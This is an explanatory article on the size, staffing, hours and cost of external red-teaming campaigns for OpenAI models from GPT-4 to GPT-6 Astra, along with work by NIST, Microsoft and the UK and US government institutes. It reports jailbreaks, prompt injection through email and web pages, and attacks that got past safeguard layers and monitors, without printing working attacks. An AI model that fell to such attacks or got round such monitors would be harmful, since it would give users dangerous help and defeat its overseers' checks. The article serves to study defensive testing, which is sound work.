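# Scale, staffing and cost of expert red-teaming campaigns before AI model release

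## What an external red-teaming campaign is and where its costs arise

Red teaming, in artificial intelligence, is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find harmful or unsafe behaviour in a model or product. A tester may try to get a chatbot to help with a weapon, or an image generator to make sexual pictures it should refuse to make. Developers do this before releasing a new model, while they can still fix the problems found, and many bring in outsiders for part of the work, such as biologists, security specialists, speakers of particular languages and commercial testing firms. Developers usually include a summary in the system card, the document they publish with a model to report its safety testing and safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops harmful output, such as training the model to refuse, using a second model to monitor it, or banning an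 account.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American planners used the same colours in the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

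The cost of an external red-teaming campaign is hard to find out. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six exercises, five run by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and one held at the hacker conference DEF CON, and did not find a complete monetary cost for any of them. Organisers usually disclosed some cost, such as an hourly rate, when the testers were crowdworkers, but disclosed no such figure when they were experts. An account of the cost therefore has to begin with who does what, in which order, and what has to be paid for.

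### Outsiders, crowds and programs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines AI red teaming as a structured exercise that probes a system for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. This definition is broad, and Feffer and colleagues found no agreed definition across the 104 research papers they surveyed. Three distinctions matter for cost.

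External red teamers are independent testers, or employees of outside firms or government institutes, who test a developer's models. Internal red teamers are the developer's own staff. The white paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends internal teams for early observations and for cases where trade secrets or legal problems rule outsiders out. Outsiders add knowledge that the developer lacks, and some independence. A developer may also divide external testing by risk domain, a kind of harm tested as a unit. Amazon (2025) used ActiveFence for areas such as hate speech and extremism, Deloitte for biological risks, and Nemesys Insights, a small specialist firm, for radiological and nuclear risks.

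In the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the expert exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Because of the short time limit, some crowd testers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder risk areas may have gone untested. NIST also describes a combined form, in which experts check or rework prompts that members of the public wrote.

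In manual testing people write the attacks, and in automated testing a program does. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says that automated methods easily produce many attacks but tend to either repeat known strategies or produce new ones that fail. NIST says that testing led by an AI model can be more cost effective than using human testers alone, and that people and programs may be suited to eliciting different harms. A program that is cheaper per attack may therefore still be a poor substitute for a person.

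### Tests that resemble red teaming

A pilot by NIST (2025) ran three kinds of test on small AI applications, including a travel planner. In "model testing", the planner received a fixed list of questions about a trip from Gaithersburg to Baltimore. In red teaming, people tried to make it invent landmarks or state false routes with confidence. In "field testing", people used it to plan a journey as they might in ordinary life. A benchmark run is a form of model testing, and repeating it takes little human labour once the questions exist. An early customer trial is close to field testing. Customers may find failures, but searching for them is not their job, so their hours should not be counted as red-teaming labour.

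*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. A red teamer, by contrast, can do useful work by finding one serious failure and has no duty to check the company's records.

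OpenAI has changed what it counts as red teaming. For Ahmad and colleagues (2024), red teaming included scientists' assessments of how well a model could develop protocols for biological experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) classifies expert assessment of a model's capabilities as "subject-matter expert probing" and reserves "red teaming" for work that stress-tests particular safeguards and supplies data for evaluations. A biologist doing much the same job could count as a red teamer in the 2024 paper but not in the 2025 document, so tester counts from different years may not be comparable.

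### A campaign, step by step

A campaign is one red-teaming effort with a set question, group of testers, model version and period. Ahmad and colleagues list four steps, the last of which covers everything that happens after the testers hand in their reports and is a lot of work in itself.

The developer starts by choosing which risks to test and whom to recruit. Staff consider what harm they fear, who might suffer it and who might cause it. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, misleading pictures and bias mattered more. Each choice calls for different testers, who may also need to vary in profession, age, region or language. Costs at this stage come from recruiting and vetting them. Vetting includes checking for conflicts of interest because early access can give a tester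 an unfair advantage in research or business, as Ahmad and colleagues note. There is also legal work, such as the confidentiality agreements that OpenAI has its outside assessors sign.

The choice of model version can add engineering costs, because the developer may have to specially train or host a version without safeguards. Access to such a version also requires tighter security.

The testers then need an interface, instructions and a format for their reports. OpenAI has given testers programmatic access, the ordinary product, or a purpose-built platform that shows several answers side by side, and someone has to build and run whichever is used. Instructions cost much less but may matter a great deal. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports 22,500 attacks on five models by a program given 45 versions of the instructions. Attacks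 succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they spelled out definitions of harm. Because no human testers took part, it is unclear how far the result applies to human experts.

When people speak of the cost of red teaming, they usually mean the testing itself, which is measured in tester-hours, each being one hour of work by one red teamer. Much of that time can go on looking for a jailbreak, an input or method that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across nearly all harmful requests in a domain. Testers also have to record the prompt and the answer, the type of harm, and a severity rating with reasons. Spending their days thinking like attackers and reading harmful material can hurt testers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health resources, informed consent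 and fair compensation, so the cost of testing includes care for testers as well as their pay.

Staff check each report against policy to see whether a rule covers the output and whether the output breaks it. If no rule applies, someone has to write one or decide how the model should behave. Testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering, for example, and OpenAI made it a rule that the model should use only its preset voices. This work takes skill, and a count of tester-hours doesn't include it. In NIST's pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations from three kinds of test, or about three per conversation. Even on everyday subjects like television spoilers and recipes, they could not tell whether the application had broken its rules in 111 of 741 judgements on that question. Judging whether a laboratory protocol would work is presumably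 harder, and fewer people can do it.

The last piece of work is repair and retesting, so a developer must budget for engineers as well as testers. Before the release of an early DALL-E system, outside testers found a class of prompts that got past its defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences. Engineers can also turn good findings into automated tests for later models. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track every issue, rank it by risk, fix it, and verify that the fix hasn't caused new problems. They consider an exercise without these steps merely performative.

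Ahmad and colleagues describe this form of red teaming as resource intensive in both operational time and money, and acknowledge that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to use it effectively at scale. They do not give a total cost. They expect that judging whether an answer is dangerous will require more knowledge as models become more capable, and say that testers may need more effort to get a harmful answer as models become more robust. Better automation could offset some of this by saving human time for the areas where it is most valuable.

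### Which version the testers get

A developer saves its model at many points in training. Each saved version is a checkpoint, and it may differ from the one that customers eventually use. "Post-training" below means the later stage of training that makes a raw model useful as an assistant and teaches it to refuse. Ahmad and colleagues set out four kinds of access:

| Version | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
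|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Early capabilities, in time to inform the first rounds of post-training | The safety of the eventual product, and often part of the model's ability |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether refusals hold, and what post-training has added to the model's abilities | The safety of the eventual product |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the surrounding system | Whether system-level defences hold as well | Policy enforcement and incident response that exist only in the live service |
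| After release | How the whole product behaves, enforcement included | The chance to act before users have access |

Early access gives a developer time to change the training if testers find a danger, but the findings may be out of date by launch. Suppose a tester spends a week documenting dangerous answers from a version without safeguards, and the developer then trains the model to refuse such requests. The report still shows what the model could do if the refusals failed, but someone has to spend more hours testing whether they will fail. Testers may also underestimate how dangerous the model will be at launch, because a raw checkpoint is awkward to use and often less helpful than the finished model.

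Some early test results remain useful after the model changes. OpenAI reports that it used outside experts' findings from testing GPT-4o to build evaluations around weaknesses in earlier checkpoints. Findings from late testing can also be out of date some months after launch, because developers keep changing models after release.

### Four measures of size

Developers and researchers describe the size of red-teaming work in units that cannot be converted into one another. Headcount is the number of people who took part, and it affects recruiting costs and the range of backgrounds in the group. Tester-hours measure labour, so they track wages most closely when testers are paid by the hour. A bounty is paid for a successful finding, however long it took. Calendar days run from the first access to the last and matter most for the launch date. The six or seven months in the 2024 survey are calendar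 time and do not show how many hours testers worked. Attempts are the attacks that testers or programs made. One exercise in that survey produced a public set of 38,961 attacks.

An invented campaign shows how far these can diverge. A developer wants to know whether its new model will help someone plan a violent attack. In the first round, 40 members of the public work five hours each over four days and make 12 attempts an hour. In the second, eight specialists work 50 hours each over four weeks. They make only three attempts an hour because each attempt is a long conversation that they must check for accuracy.

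| Measure (invented figures) | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 40 | 8 |
| Tester-hours | 200 | 400 |
| Calendar days | 4 | 28 |
| Attempts | 2,400 | 1,200 |

The second round has a fifth as many people as the first and makes half as many attempts, but it takes twice the labour and lasts seven times as long. If the specialists also run a program that makes another 60,000 attempts overnight, the round's number of attempts grows about fiftyfold. Its headcount, length and specialist labour hardly change, but the staff who judge the results have far more work.

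Yield, the number of confirmed findings per tester-hour or per dollar, has a similar weakness because it counts every finding equally, whatever its severity. Suppose the public produced 30 confirmed findings in the first round and the specialists produced 10 in the second. The specialists' yield would be 0.025 findings per hour, a sixth of the public's 0.15, even if most of the public's findings were rude jokes and one of the specialists' was a workable plan.

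## Headcounts and hours that developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that over 400 external testers and experts spent more than 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The total covers all of the red-teaming campaigns and averages about 12.5 hours per person. OpenAI had published a headcount but no hours for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Its account of outside jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, includes neither.

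The headcount and hours reported for GPT-5 are the best place to start, because the two figures are much more informative together than separately. However, one pair of numbers is limited evidence, and this pair also has problems.

### OpenAI's counts from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The table covers OpenAI's releases only. "Not stated" means that OpenAI's account of the red teaming gives no figure.

| Release | External testers | Hours | Languages | Period | Areas tested |
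|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | More than 50 experts | Not stated | Not stated | Recruitment from August 2022 | Included cybersecurity and biological risk |
| GPT-4o (2024) | More than 100 | Not stated | 45 | March to June 2024 | Speech, disallowed content, misinformation, bias |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Over 400 | More than 5,000 | Not stated | Not stated as a whole | Attack planning, jailbreaks, prompt injection, biological weapons |
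| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | No figure in the card's introduction | No figure in the card's introduction | No figure in the card's introduction | Before release | Cybersecurity and biology |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Four organisations, people not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Jailbreaks |

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. More than 50 experts took part, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and they tested both early versions and later ones with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI asked them to probe the model, attack it and give general feedback, and it used "red teaming" as an informal name for its adversarial testing. Some of the experts may therefore have spent most of their time on assessment and little on attack. OpenAI described the exercise as early and qualitative, and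 warned that it was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks.

In the system card for GPT-4o, a model that could listen and speak, OpenAI counted more than 100 external red teamers. They came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. They held live conversations with the model, looked for unexpected abilities and risks, and attacked the safeguards while engineers were still improving them. OpenAI also listed their self-reported areas of expertise, which ranged from chemistry and biology to steganography (hiding messages inside other data).

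Coverage of some languages may have been thin. If each tester had worked in one language and OpenAI had spread them evenly, each language would have had about two testers. Many presumably worked in English, so some languages may have had only one tester, who would have had to cover violence, self-harm, misinformation, bias and everything else on the list.

The GPT-5 total covers many campaigns. OpenAI ran some on its own research platform before deployment, some through its developer API, and some inside ChatGPT. The campaigns focused mainly on violent attack planning, reliable jailbreaks, biological weapons and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. OpenAI describes this work as an assessment of gpt-5-thinking, the deeper reasoning model in a family that also included a fast model and several smaller ones. A total "per release"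 may therefore mostly cover one model out of several.

The 13 languages mentioned in the GPT-5 card come from a test of the model's knowledge, for which professional translators translated an exam. The test was not part of the red teaming, so the figure does not belong in the languages column.

The information gets sparser in 2026. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted red teaming of the model's advanced cyber and biological capabilities without giving its size. Two days before its next big release, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised in *Path to Astra* (2026) to share further details of its cyber safeguard testing in the system card.

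OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains more detail, though little of it concerns labour. Four private organisations did the dedicated jailbreak testing, using human experts and automated methods. Unlike ordinary users, their testers were told which stage of the defences had blocked an attempt. OpenAI also explains how it judged the severity of a jailbreak, but does not report how many people the four organisations assigned to the testing or how long they spent on it.

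In that part of the card, OpenAI estimates that one measured portion of its automated red teaming took 200,000 GPU-hours, a GPU being the kind of chip that runs AI models. The figure is in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip and corresponds to about 1,200 of them running for a week. It includes only the computing that the tested model used, not the computing used by the programs that attacked it.

### Two totals for GPT-5

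The edition of the GPT-5 card online in 2026 gives 5,000 hours for over 400 testers and experts. Readers who quoted the same sentence soon after the card's release gave "more than 9,000 hours" for the same number of testers and experts. OpenAI dates some other changes to the card, such as a section added in April 2026, but the sentence with the hours has no such note.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), also gives the number 5,000, but seems to use it for something narrower. A passage about biological risk mentions 5,000 hours of red teaming "with partners like the CAISI and UK AISI" (the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British government's AI Security Institute). The card's figure covers every campaign, including those on violent attacks and prompt injection.

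OpenAI may have discovered that 9,000 was wrong and corrected the card to match the announcement. Alternatively, the 5,000 hours in the announcement may have been part of the 9,000, perhaps the work on biological risk, in which case the edit to the card introduced an error. The announcement is ambiguous because it gives the hours under a heading on biology, but in a sentence about testing under the Preparedness Framework, which also covers cyberattack. The framework is OpenAI's set of rules for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. A correction is the simpler explanation, but this is a guess.

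For an estimate of labour, it seems safest to carry both figures:

| | Edition online in 2026 | As quoted soon after release |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours | More than 5,000 | More than 9,000 |
| Average per tester (arithmetic) | About 12.5 | About 22.5 |
| Working years of 1,800 hours (estimate) | About 2.8 | About 5 |

The bottom row shows that, on either figure, the four hundred testers together did as much work as three to five full-time employees do in a year.

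The true average could also be somewhat above or below 12.5 hours per tester, because "more than 5,000" hours and "over 400" testers are both lower bounds. It is unclear whether OpenAI counted people who took part in two campaigns once or twice. The average also doesn't show how much the hours varied between testers. If the 25 people who tested GPT-5 on violent attack planning had worked a hypothetical 80 hours each, they would have accounted for 2,000 of the 5,000 hours, leaving eight hours for each of the other 375 testers.

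The hours that OpenAI has tied to particular campaigns are too few to account for the gap. Two of the biological campaigns for GPT-5 together took about 460 hours, less than a tenth of even the lower total. Most of the labour must have gone elsewhere, such as to the attack-planning team, the tests inside ChatGPT or the government institutes' testing.

### Who counts as an external red teamer

System cards mention many outsiders, and it is easy to count the wrong ones. In most cases, a person counts as an external red-teamer if the developer does not employ them and their task is to make the model or its safeguards fail. Many people in OpenAI's documents meet only one of these conditions.

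| Group | Size | Their task | External red teamers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-planning team, GPT-5 | 25 | Seek help with planning violence | Yes |
| Microsoft AI Red Team, GPT-5 | More than 70 | Attack several checkpoints | Yes, on a separate line |
| Early-access partners, GPT-5.5 | Nearly 200 | Use the model and give feedback | No |
| Mental health experts, GPT-5 update | More than 170 | Advise on answers and judge them | No |
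| PhD scientists, GPT-5 | 19 | Sit a test, for comparison with the model | No |
| Workshop guests, GPT-6 Astra | 25 | Advise on biological threats | No |

The attack-planning team is a clear case, even though part of its work was rating. Its members had backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security. They talked to GPT-5 and an older model side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated which answers were safer. They also looked for jailbreaks and for information useful to an attacker, and OpenAI let them decide what to try.

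The nearly 200 early-access partners for GPT-5.5 are the group most likely to be miscounted as red teamers, because theirs is the only headcount in the introduction to the model's system card. OpenAI says it collected feedback from them on "real use cases", and lists targeted red teaming separately in the same sentence. The partners took part in an early customer trial, so their time does not belong in a red-teaming total. It is also unclear how many people were involved, since one partner could be a company with dozens of users.

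The mental health experts are harder to classify as red-teamers. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI update GPT-5 in October 2025 to deal better with users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the updated model with the August version. The clinicians mostly wrote and rated answers and advised on what a good answer would be, which does not involve attacking the model. The original GPT-5 system card describes clinicians in a similar role, giving feedback on OpenAI's definitions of a concerning conversation and on its evaluation methods.

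Still, there is an argument for counting them. A psychiatrist who judges whether an answer would harm a suicidal patient would probably count under OpenAI's broad 2024 usage, but not under its narrower 2025 usage. A psychiatrist whom OpenAI asked to pose as a patient and provoke a harmful reply would count under either. The narrower usage is better for measuring cost because it separates the hours people spend looking for failures from the hours they spend on design.

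Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks testing several checkpoints of GPT-5, using more than 70 security and safety experts and an automated tool that produced almost a million conversations. OpenAI calls these experts "internal", but they work for Microsoft, which makes them external red teamers by the usual definition. Microsoft is not fully independent, however, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 on Microsoft's supercomputers, according to OpenAI's launch announcement.

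Microsoft presumably paid its own experts, in which case OpenAI's budget would leave out part of the cost of testing GPT-5. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's total of over 400 includes the 70 Microsoft experts, since OpenAI gives that total at the start of its chapter on red teaming and discusses Microsoft at the end. If the 70 are extra, at least 470 outsiders attacked GPT-5. It is therefore best to record a partner company's staff on a separate line.

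The question of who pays also applies to testing by government institutes, which OpenAI has categorized inconsistently. The GPT-5 announcement names CAISI and UK AISI as partners in its 5,000 hours of red-teaming. The contents list of the GPT-5.5 system card has separate headings for UK AISI's testing of cyber safeguards and for "External Red-teaming Campaigns". A total for the campaigns alone would therefore omit the institute's hours for GPT-5.5, while the GPT-5 total seems to include such hours.

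The remaining groups are easier to exclude because they helped decide what to test but did not try to break the model. For GPT-5, 19 scientists with doctorates answered questions about laboratory protocols so that OpenAI could compare the model's score with theirs. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts about where to set its danger thresholds for biology, and held a two-day workshop where 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders discussed how an attacker might proceed.

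Some outside organisations that worked on Astra also fall outside the count or are borderline cases. Irregular, a security company, measured the model's capability to carry out cyberattacks in isolated test environments. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, also measured capability, and used a standard test to see which harmful requests the safeguards refused. Gray Swan, a testing company, ran 1,810 attacks selected from its contests earlier in 2026. People invented those attacks months before Astra's release, so counting their hours under Astra would be wrong.

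The word "expert" can also be misleading. In the "expert-led assessments" described in the Astra card, the model tried to break into a web browser and an operating system while OpenAI's own staff supervised and checked the results. OpenAI forbade these experts to give the model any ideas, because the purpose was to see what it could do alone. Their hours are therefore neither external nor red teaming in the narrow sense.

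The total depends heavily on the counting rule. Adding the 400 testers, Microsoft's 70, the 19 scientists and the 170 mental health experts gives about 660 people for GPT-5 and its October update. That is nearly two-thirds more than OpenAI's own figure, but of the extra people, only Microsoft's 70 would have added any attacks.

### What the totals can support

The GPT-5 figures show that a large developer testing a major model in 2025 used hundreds of outside people and thousands of hours. One published total for hours is almost twice the other, but both are in the thousands. The true figure could be in the tens of thousands only if OpenAI left out a great deal of work that it had every reason to mention.

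Headcounts are also some guide to change within one company. OpenAI's went from more than 50 for GPT-4 to more than 100 for GPT-4o and over 400 for GPT-5, an eightfold rise in about two and a half years. The rise is better evidence of breadth than of expense, since OpenAI was testing more kinds of harm and more parts of the product, and needed more kinds of people. Outside red teaming did not necessarily become eight times as expensive, because the hours per person may have fallen. GPT-4's experts were available for up to seven months. If 50 of them had each worked 100 hours in that time (again an invented figure), or a little over three hours a week, they would have put in 5,000 hours, as much as the 400 testers of GPT-5.

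The change from 400 testers to four organisations is a change of unit, so it does not show that fewer people took part. Four firms might supply a dozen testers or several hundred. Other people were also involved, since OpenAI says in the same card that it evaluated Astra on difficult requests drawn partly from "adversarial human red-teaming". The role of automation does seem to have changed. OpenAI described the scale of its testing in human hours in 2025 and in GPU-hours in 2026.

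The GPU-hours cannot replace the missing person-hours, and they may not be comparable from year to year. OpenAI says its attacking programs have become more efficient, so the same amount of computing now produces a more effective test. A later card could therefore report fewer GPU-hours for a harder test.

Headcounts and total hours are poor measures of skill because they count a retired intelligence officer and a student equally. Experience with a particular developer also matters. The four organisations that tested Astra had worked with OpenAI over several launches, and OpenAI says this let them learn its policies and safeguards and refine their attacks. They probably got more done in an hour than newcomers who first had to learn the rules. If so, a developer that keeps the same testers could report fewer hours from one release to the next without testing any less thoroughly.

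Access similarly affects intensity. Users of the ordinary product see only that a request has failed. Astra's outside testers could see which stage of the safeguards had stopped them, and OpenAI believes this allowed a much more systematic search for weak points. A table of total hours would not distinguish a 500-hour campaign with this feedback from one without it.

Comparisons between developers are weaker still, because a ranking by testers or hours would mostly reflect how each developer counts. Amazon, for instance, has named the outside firms that tested its model in particular risk domains, but a list of firms cannot be compared with a headcount. When two companies both publish headcounts, one may include early customers, government staff or people who only rated answers, while the other leaves them out. Different products also require different testers. A company whose model speaks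 needs testers for voices and accents, and one whose model can write working cyberattacks needs fewer testers with rarer skills.

### No common standard for disclosure

Feffer and colleagues found in 2024 that there was no standard for what developers should disclose about a red-teaming exercise. OpenAI's system cards since then give little sign that one has emerged. The company reported the number of people and hours for GPT-5, then the number of organisations and GPU-hours for Astra. Readers cannot convert between these measures, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI's use of outside labour has grown or shrunk since August 2025.

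OpenAI's own guidance may be part of the reason. Ahmad and colleagues write that after external red teaming, a developer may publish which versions the testers had and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and areas of focus, and selected examples that influenced decisions. This list is useful for understanding what kind of testing took place, but it includes neither a headcount nor hours, and it is optional. OpenAI could therefore follow it fully without disclosing the scale of the testing.

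The safeguards section of the Astra card is a public summary of a longer internal report, and OpenAI says the full version contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but it would be a weak one for withholding the number of testers, which would be of almost no use to an attacker. Commercial confidentiality is a more plausible obstacle, since competitors and suppliers could roughly estimate the bill by multiplying the hours by a guessed hourly rate.

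A useful disclosure would need only the number of distinct people, their hours in each campaign, the version they tested, and whether the total includes contest participants, government staff and employees of partner companies. OpenAI must already have had most of this information for GPT-5, because it could not otherwise have added up the hours or reported that exactly 25 people tested the model on attack planning.

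## Hours and findings in individual campaigns

OpenAI's fullest account of a single GPT-5 campaign concerns biological weapons. OpenAI contracted 19 red teamers with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks in its developer API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. It also asked them to judge whether an attacker could quickly get useful information that way. They spent about 380 hours over ten days and reported 46 potential jailbreaks.

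Testers averaged 20 hours each, or two hours a day, so most were probably fitting the work around other jobs. About half had substantial experience attacking earlier OpenAI models through the API. OpenAI chose the others for their background in computational biology, because it also wanted to know whether the API could speed up the use of biological design software. The testers discussed their work and built on each other's discoveries in a Slack channel.

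This sharing probably saved time, but it makes the 46 reports harder to interpret. If one tester found a weakness and five others reported variations on it, OpenAI would have received six reports of one problem. OpenAI doesn't give the number of distinct weaknesses. The overlap can be large. In a contest Gray Swan ran on the same model, 277 successful reports fell into six distinct types.

### What counts as a finding

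OpenAI divided the hours by the number of reports and got about 8.2 hours per report. Most of the 46 reports included content that broke OpenAI's rules on biological threats, but only three contained specific, actionable information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a weapon. OpenAI says its generation monitor, a second model that checks the first one's answers, would have blocked all three.

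| What counts as a finding | Number | Tester-hours per finding (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported jailbreak | 46 | About 8 |
| A report with practically useful information | 3 | About 127 |
| Useful information that the monitor would have let through | 0 | None found in 380 hours |

The hours per finding therefore vary at least fifteenfold within one campaign, depending on what counts as a finding. An engineer who is retraining the model's refusals can learn something from all 46 reports, since nearly all of them show the model producing output it shouldn't. Someone deciding whether the product is safe to launch cares mostly about the last row. A testing firm could truthfully advertise a jailbreak every eight hours, even though a dangerous one took three weeks of full-time work.

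The two lower rows are also based on very few findings. If useful findings occur at random and at a steady rate, three in 380 hours is compatible with a true average of about 43 to 610 hours per finding (an estimate, at 95% confidence). On the same assumption, finding none in 380 hours doesn't rule out a true rate of about one per 100 hours.

The zero is also uncertain. A prototype of the monitoring system was running during the campaign, and OpenAI claims that the generation monitor would have stopped the three useful answers. But testers whose answers had been blocked would presumably have tried something else, and nobody knows whether they would have succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had inside information about the safeguards, found one jailbreak of GPT-5 that got past every layer. OpenAI was patching it when it published the system card, and says that developing the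 attack would have triggered enough alerts to get an ordinary user banned.

These figures also leave out the time spent sorting the reports. If an expert needed two hours per report (a hypothetical figure), the 46 reports would have added 92 hours, equal to about a quarter of the testers' own time.

### The other GPT-5 campaigns

OpenAI gives hours for only one other GPT-5 campaign, in which FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, spent 80 hours attacking the API. For the rest, OpenAI gives some combination of headcount, calendar time and results.

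| Campaign | People | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological jailbreaks through the API | 19 | About 380 hours in 10 days | 46 reports, 3 practically useful |
| FAR.AI's test of the API | Not stated | 80 hours in one week | Partial vulnerabilities only |
| Biological risk, comparison with an older model | Not stated | Not stated | GPT-5 safer in 60% of ratings |
| Violent attack planning, comparison with an older model | 25 | Not stated | GPT-5 safer in 65% of ratings |
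| Prompt injection | Two outside groups | Two weeks | 47 reports, 10 notable |
| Microsoft AI Red Team | More than 70 | Several weeks | General conclusions, no count |

FAR.AI spent 80 hours on testing in one week, the equivalent of two people working full time. It found several partial vulnerabilities, including a general-purpose jailbreak that got through some of the safeguard layers. It also found a possible way past the monitoring system, but this made the model's answers much worse. It did not find a jailbreak that got high-quality answers past all the safeguards. FAR.AI also gave OpenAI its opinion on which defences had improved and which were brittle, which a count of findings would leave out.

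Hours per finding can't be calculated for the two comparison campaigns, because their main result was a percentage. OpenAI reports that in a blind comparison, the 25 attack-planning specialists judged GPT-5 safer than o3, the company's older reasoning model, 65% of the time. It attributes the difference to how much detail the models gave and to GPT-5's training to give a safe, general answer where an older model might have refused or complied.

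In a campaign like this, extra hours mostly make the results more precise. The margin of error was about 1.4 percentage points for attack planning and about 7 for the biological comparison. If every rating were an independent vote, those margins would correspond to roughly 4,500 and 200 ratings. OpenAI adjusted the results by conversation and by tester, so the actual counts may be quite different, but the attack-planning campaign was evidently much larger. If each rating took five to ten minutes, which is a guess, 4,500 ratings would have taken the 25 specialists a combined 375 to 750 hours.

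OpenAI ran a third biological campaign, in which testers tried to get the most complete answers they could on ten set topics. They got similar amounts of information from GPT-5 and o3, though often slightly more from o3. OpenAI does not give the number of testers or the hours they worked.

Two outside groups tested prompt injection by attacking ChatGPT's connections to services such as email. About one in five of their reports described a notable issue, compared with one in fifteen of the biologists' reports. OpenAI changed some of the safeguards before release and planned more work on the remaining risks. The number of testers is unknown, so the hours can only be guessed. If each group had between one and five people working full time, they would have spent 160 to 800 hours in total over the two weeks, or 16 to 80 hours per notable issue.

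Microsoft's exercise was the broadest, covering 18 areas of harm, from malware and weapons to sexual content and emotional dependence on the chatbot. That is about four experts per area if each covered only one. The experts concluded that GPT-5 was at least as safe as o3 in most of the critical areas. Long attacks tailored to the model sometimes worked, but they took a lot of effort and generally produced only moderately harmful material. Microsoft also found that the model could get better at recognising some situations where a user is in distress. OpenAI does not report how many separate problems Microsoft found, so there is no way to calculate a yield.

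OpenAI now gives a total of "more than 5,000" hours for all its GPT-5 campaigns, but seventy people working full time for two weeks would put in 5,600. Either most of Microsoft's experts worked part time or OpenAI left their hours out of its total.

The two campaigns with stated hours account for under a tenth of the 5,000 hours, and OpenAI's documents differ on which work that total covers. The system card gives the figure for all the red teaming, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published a month after the launch, describes "5000+ hours" of testing of its biological safeguards "across three different safeguards testing campaigns". If these were the three biological campaigns, the two without stated hours must have taken more than 4,600 hours between them. That is hard to believe, because they included a comparison whose 7-point margin of error suggests a small sample.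 More likely, OpenAI meant the three groups into which the card sorts all its campaigns (internal platform, API and ChatGPT) and mistakenly described them all as biological.

### ChatGPT agent

Three weeks before GPT-5, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software for a user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), 16 members of its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts, tested the agent's biological safeguards. All of them had relevant doctorates and had worked on earlier biological campaigns for OpenAI. Each chose a scoring rubric based on a realistic threat and tried to get the agent to give answers that scored as high as possible on it.

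The testers made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe. They also flagged 69 that they considered safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content, so the number of real failures may be lower than 16.

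The system card doesn't give the number of hours the 16 experts worked. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the day after the launch that OpenAI had given "16 PhD security researchers" 40 hours to test the product, and that they had found seven universal exploits. This seems to confuse the 16 experts with two other groups, FAR.AI and AISI. FAR.AI worked the 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, or about one every 13 hours. AISI found the seven universal exploits. The article credits both groups correctly further down.

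The mistake matters for cost estimates because it leads to figures that OpenAI's published information doesn't support. Sixteen people working 40 hours each would be 640 tester-hours, or 40 for each submission over the threshold, compared with 2.5 if the whole team worked 40 hours in total.

AISI found its seven attacks over four rounds, in which OpenAI patched the safeguards and AISI tried again. AISI began with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, and the attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent too. OpenAI says it patched all seven. This work is hard to assign to a launch budget because it doesn't belong to any one release. From May to August 2025, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports covering ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and the two teams met about once a week.

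CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the US government, also tested ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Its team found two security flaws that it at first considered useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team combined them with another weakness into an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Before the further analysis, the team would have reported no usable findings, so the hours per finding can also depend on when the findings are counted. Some of this testing took place after release and would not count as a pre-launch cost.

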